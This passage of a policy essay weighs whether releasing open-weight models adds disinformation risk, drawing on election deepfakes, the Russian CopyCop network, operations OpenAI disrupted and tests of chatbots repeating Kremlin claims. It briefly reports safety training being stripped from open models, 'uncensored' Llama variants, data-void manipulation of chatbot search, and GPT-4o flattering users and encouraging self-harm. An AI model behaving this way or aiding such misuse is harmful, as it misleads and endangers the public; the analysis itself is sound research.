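Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about disinformation mostly holds despite this change, because they compared AI fakes with Photoshop and old photographs. NTIA's third condition is more vulnerable because it compares each future release with the weights already in circulation.

The growth also has a limit if models only make writing cheaper. For a campaign that spends 10% of its budget on generation, the limit is about 11%, and a third increase of 5% would exceed it. For the harm to keep compounding, models would also have to make distribution cheaper or the content more persuasive.

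### The burden of proof

Supporters of access controls argue that developers should have to show a model is safe before they publish it, because they cannot take it back. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with the larger open-weight gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety.

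NTIA acknowledged a related problem with its own approach. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model might appear only after its release.

Kapoor and colleagues put more of the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They think policymakers should consider further intervention once research has shown a significant marginal risk, and that rules that weigh heavily on open developers need sufficient justification. AI Frontiers defends this position at greater length, arguing that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when evidence makes them reasonably confident of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Otherwise, it argues, users would depend on a few companies for capable AI because of harms that nobody had demonstrated.

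The two sides partly agree on testing before release. AI Frontiers would accept mandatory third-party evaluations if necessary, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), whose main concern is weapons of mass destruction, calls for thorough testing. They differ over what should happen when the tests are inconclusive. Tests for disinformation often will be, because a test before release cannot show how far a campaign would spread.

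The weight given to irreversibility should depend on how bad the worst outcome is and how quickly it would arrive. A model that helped someone start a pandemic could do enormous damage before anyone responded. Disinformation campaigns usually take time, and platforms can remove accounts after a campaign has started, even though nobody can recall the model. Waiting for evidence is therefore more reasonable for disinformation than for biological weapons. This argument is weaker just before an election, when a few days of delay may be too long.

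### Closed models as a baseline

The paper that set out the framework warned against assuming that closed models are safe. That warning was reasonable in early 2024, since researchers had shown that users could get around the safeguards. But closed developers can keep improving their safeguards, while users can remove those of an open model. NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter cites researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200, and the agency thought the protections available to closed models might prove to add significant safety. Even AI Frontiers accepts that access restrictions and filters measurably lower several kinds of risk at OpenAI and Anthropic. As closed models become harder to misuse, the marginal risk of an open model rises even if the open model stays the same.

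Supporters of openness can reply that the analyst should repeat the comparison when safeguards change. They can also argue that refusals will never work well against disinformation, because a request for fifty posts against a new tax looks the same whether it comes from a legitimate campaigner or a troll farm.

This second reply only partly succeeds. A company that cannot judge a single request may still notice a suspicious pattern across many requests and close the account, but it cannot do this once people run the model themselves. Developers also have no obvious substitute that they could build into the weights. Casper and colleagues report that removing whole scientific fields from the training data can durably limit what a model knows about biological threats, but that filtering works less well for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Persuasive writing is probably at least as hard to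 filter out, because it is everywhere in ordinary text.

### Weights already in circulation

Propagandists can keep the open models they already have, so withholding a new one helps only if it could do something useful to them that the existing models cannot. NTIA also noted that limits on availability work best for models that developers have not yet released.

How much a new restriction could achieve depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that the best open-weight models were six to twelve months behind the best closed ones, and Özcan and colleagues thought the gap could keep closing. These estimates describe general capability, and the gap in persuasive ability could be different.

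As long as open models trail closed ones, an open release gives propagandists little that closed services don't already offer, except freedom from monitoring. One country can also do little alone. If the United States banned the release of American weights, propagandists could still download models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Supporters of access controls can draw the opposite lesson from the same gap. If a closed model became able to run thousands of persuasive conversations at once, platforms and governments might have a year at most to prepare before anyone could do the same without oversight. Staged release could give them some more time. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model this way, citing risks of misuse. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through its own service, and published the full weights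 only after finishing its safety evaluations. Monitored access could show whether influence operations were using a model while the developer could still close their accounts, although propagandists could avoid the monitoring by waiting for the weights.

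## 2024 to 2026: evidence from elections, influence operations and persuasion experiments

The 2024 national elections gave Kapoor and Narayanan a chance to check their prediction that LLaMA would not bring a wave of disinformation. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024), they examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections and judged whether each was meant to deceive. For each deceptive case, they estimated what it would have cost to make similar content without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor.

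"We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem" (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. In Venezuela, for instance, journalists used AI avatars to avoid government reprisals. Each of the other 39 would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. The fake Biden robocall of January 2024 played a fixed recording, so an impersonator could have made it about as easily. Cheap fakes, meaning deceptive media made without AI, were also far more common than AI-generated items. The News Literacy Project documented seven times as many in the 2024 US election, and in Bangladesh the ratio was above 20 to 1.

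These figures support the claim that a single fake was already cheap to make. At $300 each, 39 fakes cost less than $12,000, which any national campaign could afford. But people who fear open models worry mostly about volume, and 10,000 different videos at the same price would cost $3 million. A database of cases that journalists noticed is a poor place to look for such a campaign. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may be missing entries, but point out that a similar list from the German Marshall Fund had only 133. Both lists could easily miss a network of accounts if nobody recognised its posts as machine-written, which is close to the objection Matt Salganik raised in 2023.

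The counts of cheap fakes measure how often people used each method, not how much harm it did. The essay also compares AI with older tools without separating open models from closed ones, so it provides little evidence about what releasing weights added.

### Demand and attention

Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect better technology to change the outcome, because they think demand limits misinformation more than supply does. People look for claims that fit what they already believe, and they will accept a crude fake if it fits. Additional fakes compete for the same partisans' attention. Kapoor and Narayanan think this applies best to close, polarised races in which the leading parties are about equally able to reach voters.

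If they are right, this is a better reason than any in their 2023 essays to think that cheaper content adds little harm. Simon and Altay (2025) make the case at greater length in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They describe attention as "the main bottleneck" and argue that a larger supply of misinformation matters only where demand is unmet or supply is short. They also cite a field experiment that showed more than 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads over eight months and had minimal impact. Another study they cite analyzed 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections.

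This is good evidence that advertisements rarely change votes, but some operations have other aims, such as drowning out a topic or making a fringe view look popular. Simon and Altay doubt that flooding people with content works, because most people get their news from a few sources they trust. But they allow that AI content could have more effect in "data voids", topics on which little other information exists.

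Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, agree that political deepfakes were rarer than expected but dispute the reasons. Around the 2024 elections, they interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, journalists and others who counter propaganda in both places, and consultants and influencers who make political content in India. The Indian creators feared prosecution and damage to their reputations, so they often made their use of AI obvious. Daepp and colleagues found little sign that cost or distribution held back skilled or well-funded groups. Technologists got around safeguards by running open models on their own machines, and campaigns could buy reach from influencers and content farms or message voters directly on encrypted apps.

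The market for influencers' reach weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less than Daepp and colleagues suggest. If campaigns have to pay influencers, distribution still costs money and may still cost more than the content. The study gives no prices that would show which costs more.

The evidence on detection is more of a problem for the marginal-risk argument. An Indian influencer said that ChatGPT wrote more varied captions than a hired writer would, which helped get a hashtag trending because fact-checkers notice repetition. Campaigns still paid people to post the captions. Researchers call spreading AI-reworded versions of a message "AIPasta", after "CopyPasta", the older method of posting one message through many accounts. According to *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, CopyPasta exploits people's tendency to believe claims they have seen repeatedly.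 Daepp and colleagues cite an experiment in which reworded posts were more likely than copied ones to convince participants that there was a real consensus. In this case better generation improves distribution, as Goldstein and colleagues had expected in 2023. However, the influencer used a closed model, so the example concerns AI in general rather than open models specifically.

Daepp and colleagues also report a finding that favours access controls. Indian fact-checkers saw people use ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning service, less after it introduced a fee of $1 a month. The researchers attribute the drop to the payment accounts, which identified users. Nobody could impose such a check on a voice model that people had already downloaded. Identifying users probably deters local amateurs much more than a foreign agency, which has little to fear from Indian courts.

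### DC Weekly and CopyCop

The clearest case of propagandists using open weights involves a Russian operation that had previously used a closed model. The operation's website, DC Weekly, posed as an American news site and spread false stories about Ukraine. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. The site's operators copied articles from outlets such as RT and The Gateway Pundit until 20 September, when they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite other outlets' stories with a chosen slant. The researchers could date the change because the operators left notes from the model in some articles, including one that named GPT-3.

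After the switch to AI-assisted articles, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period, on a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones. Wack and colleagues could not rule out that other changes inside the operation contributed to the increase, and the Hamas attack of 7 October also gave the site more news to cover. Still, this is the best available measurement of what a language model did for a real campaign, and it shows a large increase in output.

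DC Weekly's reach came from more than a dozen carefully invented stories that it helped to spread, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including some members of the US Congress, repeated the yacht story on social media. The rewritten news probably served mainly to make the site look genuine.

The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future calls the wider network CopyCop. Its report *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found that the network registered 120 websites in three days in May 2024 and invented more than 1,000 journalists. By early June, the AI-written articles had received "little to no amplification on social media". People had probably written the pieces aimed at particular politicians.

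Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted more than 300 new sites in the CopyCop network that year, including some in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which the network had not used before. The company believes John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The GRU reportedly helped pay for servers on which the network runs its own language models.

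Recorded Future thinks CopyCop now writes articles with one or both of two "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama-3-8b, modified to refuse less. The identification is partly guesswork. One article gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023, which roughly fits Llama-3-8b, and the company picked out the two most popular uncensored versions. There is stronger evidence that the network runs some open model itself. Dougan spoke publicly about using an uncensored Llama, and in a French television interview he showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running models locally.

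Openness had some value to him because he could retrain downloaded models without a company's permission. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that Western bias left no very good models for amplifying Russian news, and he said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to retrain them. But Recorded Future also thinks the uncensored models made mistakes more likely, because the changes that remove refusals can make a model worse at following instructions. Some articles included model output requesting clearer input. Embarrassing notes from the closed model had also appeared on DC Weekly, so the operators' carelessness probably explains part of this.

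An effect on reach is much harder to find. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried original CopyCop stories or been mentioned on social media. The others just republished rewritten news. CopyCop found its audience through pro-Russian influencers who promoted forged documents, deepfakes and interviews with fake whistleblowers. Recorded Future thinks other Russian networks, such as Portal Kombat, probably produce more content than CopyCop. CopyCop's stories still spread consistently across several platforms, which suggests that volume had little to do with its success.

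The marginal risk here depends on what the operators could have used instead. The open model added little if they could have kept using a closed one, since GPT-3 had done the same rewriting in 2023. If closed services reliably ban propagandists, the open model gave the operators a tool that nobody could take away. Even without either kind of model, they could have gone back to copying articles, as DC Weekly had done, though with lower output and in fewer languages.

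### Operations that used closed models

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian operation. It rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Russian operation a 5 and the Iranian one a 4 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

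The Russian group ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Its local staff produced most of its material and apparently did not know whom they were working for. During protests in Bolivia, the group released a fake recording in which a water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz. The government denied the claim. In Peru, by their own account, the operators impersonated an education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. After a Polish news report about one event, a member of the European Parliament called for an entry ban on the nationalist's admirers.

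The Russian and Iranian influence operations that OpenAI disrupted depended very little on a text generator. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-made fakes were a minority of the work. The operators also took credit for events they had not caused. OpenAI said both operations closely resembled complex ones from before AI (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

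The Iranian operation fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitches, and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen mostly small outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, a co-author of the DC Weekly study, told NPR that the model helped them write English authentic enough for real publications, which a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to do a few years earlier. Well-written text can earn distribution when an editor decides what to publish. Producing more text did not help in the same way. The batches of social media comments the operators generated drew few likes, views or replies.

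OpenAI could describe all this because the operators typed their plans and internal reports into its service. Recorded Future had to infer CopyCop's model from errors in published articles and from Dougan's public statements. A more careful operator with downloaded weights might leave no such trace. Even if propagandists use open and closed models equally, closed models will appear more often in the known cases. The small number of documented cases involving open weights is therefore weak evidence that such use is rare.

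Monitoring has not kept propagandists off closed models. Both groups used VPNs to hide their locations, and the first Iranian article that OpenAI found dates from July 2025, 15 months before the announcement. Banned users can also go to a competitor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. But exposure is useful even when a ban achieves little. After the October report, one outlet took down the pages of the fake authors it had published. Access controls may therefore do more to reveal campaigns than to raise their cost, and Musser's cost model leaves out that benefit.

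### Persuasive conversation

Narayanan and Kapoor made an exception for personalised conversation in 2023, and the evidence that models are good at it has since grown. Simon and Altay, who are otherwise sceptical, cite experiments in which talking to a language model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories and their worries about the HPV vaccine. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than people who persuade for a living or have similar expertise.

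Persuasion experiments show what happens once someone is talking to a model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) relied on Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for online studies. Simon and Altay point out that people might not engage in the same way without payment. They also suggest that models persuade largely by giving accurate information. A model that weakened belief in false conspiracy theories did not weaken belief in a real one, the CIA's MK Ultra programme. Simon and Altay accept, however, that a model can select true facts to support a dubious conclusion.

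These results are about the quality of generated content, and they weaken the assumption that improving it adds little. They do not show that conversation has become cheap to distribute. For them to strengthen the case for restricting weights, a downloadable model must be able to persuade about as well as a closed one.

The swarms of AI agents that Schroeder and colleagues warn about would affect distribution more directly, though the danger comes from AI agents in general rather than open weights. The operations described here reached their main audiences through influencers, editors and unwitting employees, not through autonomous accounts.

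### Chatbots that repeat propaganda

Propagandists can also reach people through chatbots the public already uses. In October 2025, ISD's *Popular chatbots are citing Russian state propaganda* reported that when ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok were tested with questions about the war in Ukraine, 18% of their answers included content attributed to the Russian state.

A year later the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which studies online disinformation, published a harsher test. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets barely covered. GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, both with web search, about these claims, including whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Each model gave 128 answers on false or contested claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70%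 of its answers and Mistral in 71%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or roughly 20% and 34% of all the answers. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 20%.

GDI picked the questions to expose this weakness, so the rates don't measure how common it is in ordinary use, and few people may ever ask about Volnoye. Still, Simon and Altay had made an exception for data voids like these. A propagandist who fills one with web pages can reach people without building an audience or paying an influencer.

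CopyCop's unread articles could still influence people through chatbots. Recorded Future warns that large quantities of pro-Russian text can shape what chatbots find and learn, and Dougan had described this as a goal in January 2025. If chatbots draw on articles that few people read, generating text cheaply also helps distribute its claims. That would make it harder to separate the cost of generating disinformation from the cost of distributing it, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

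Open weights play only a small part in this. They can help a propagandist fill hundreds of sites without supervision, but so can closed models or plain copying, and the chatbots that repeat the claims are ordinary commercial products. The obvious place to intervene is therefore how those products choose and present their sources. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it they appeared for one. The share of answers that agreed with the false claim did not clearly change, though 34 answers are too few to detect a modest effect.
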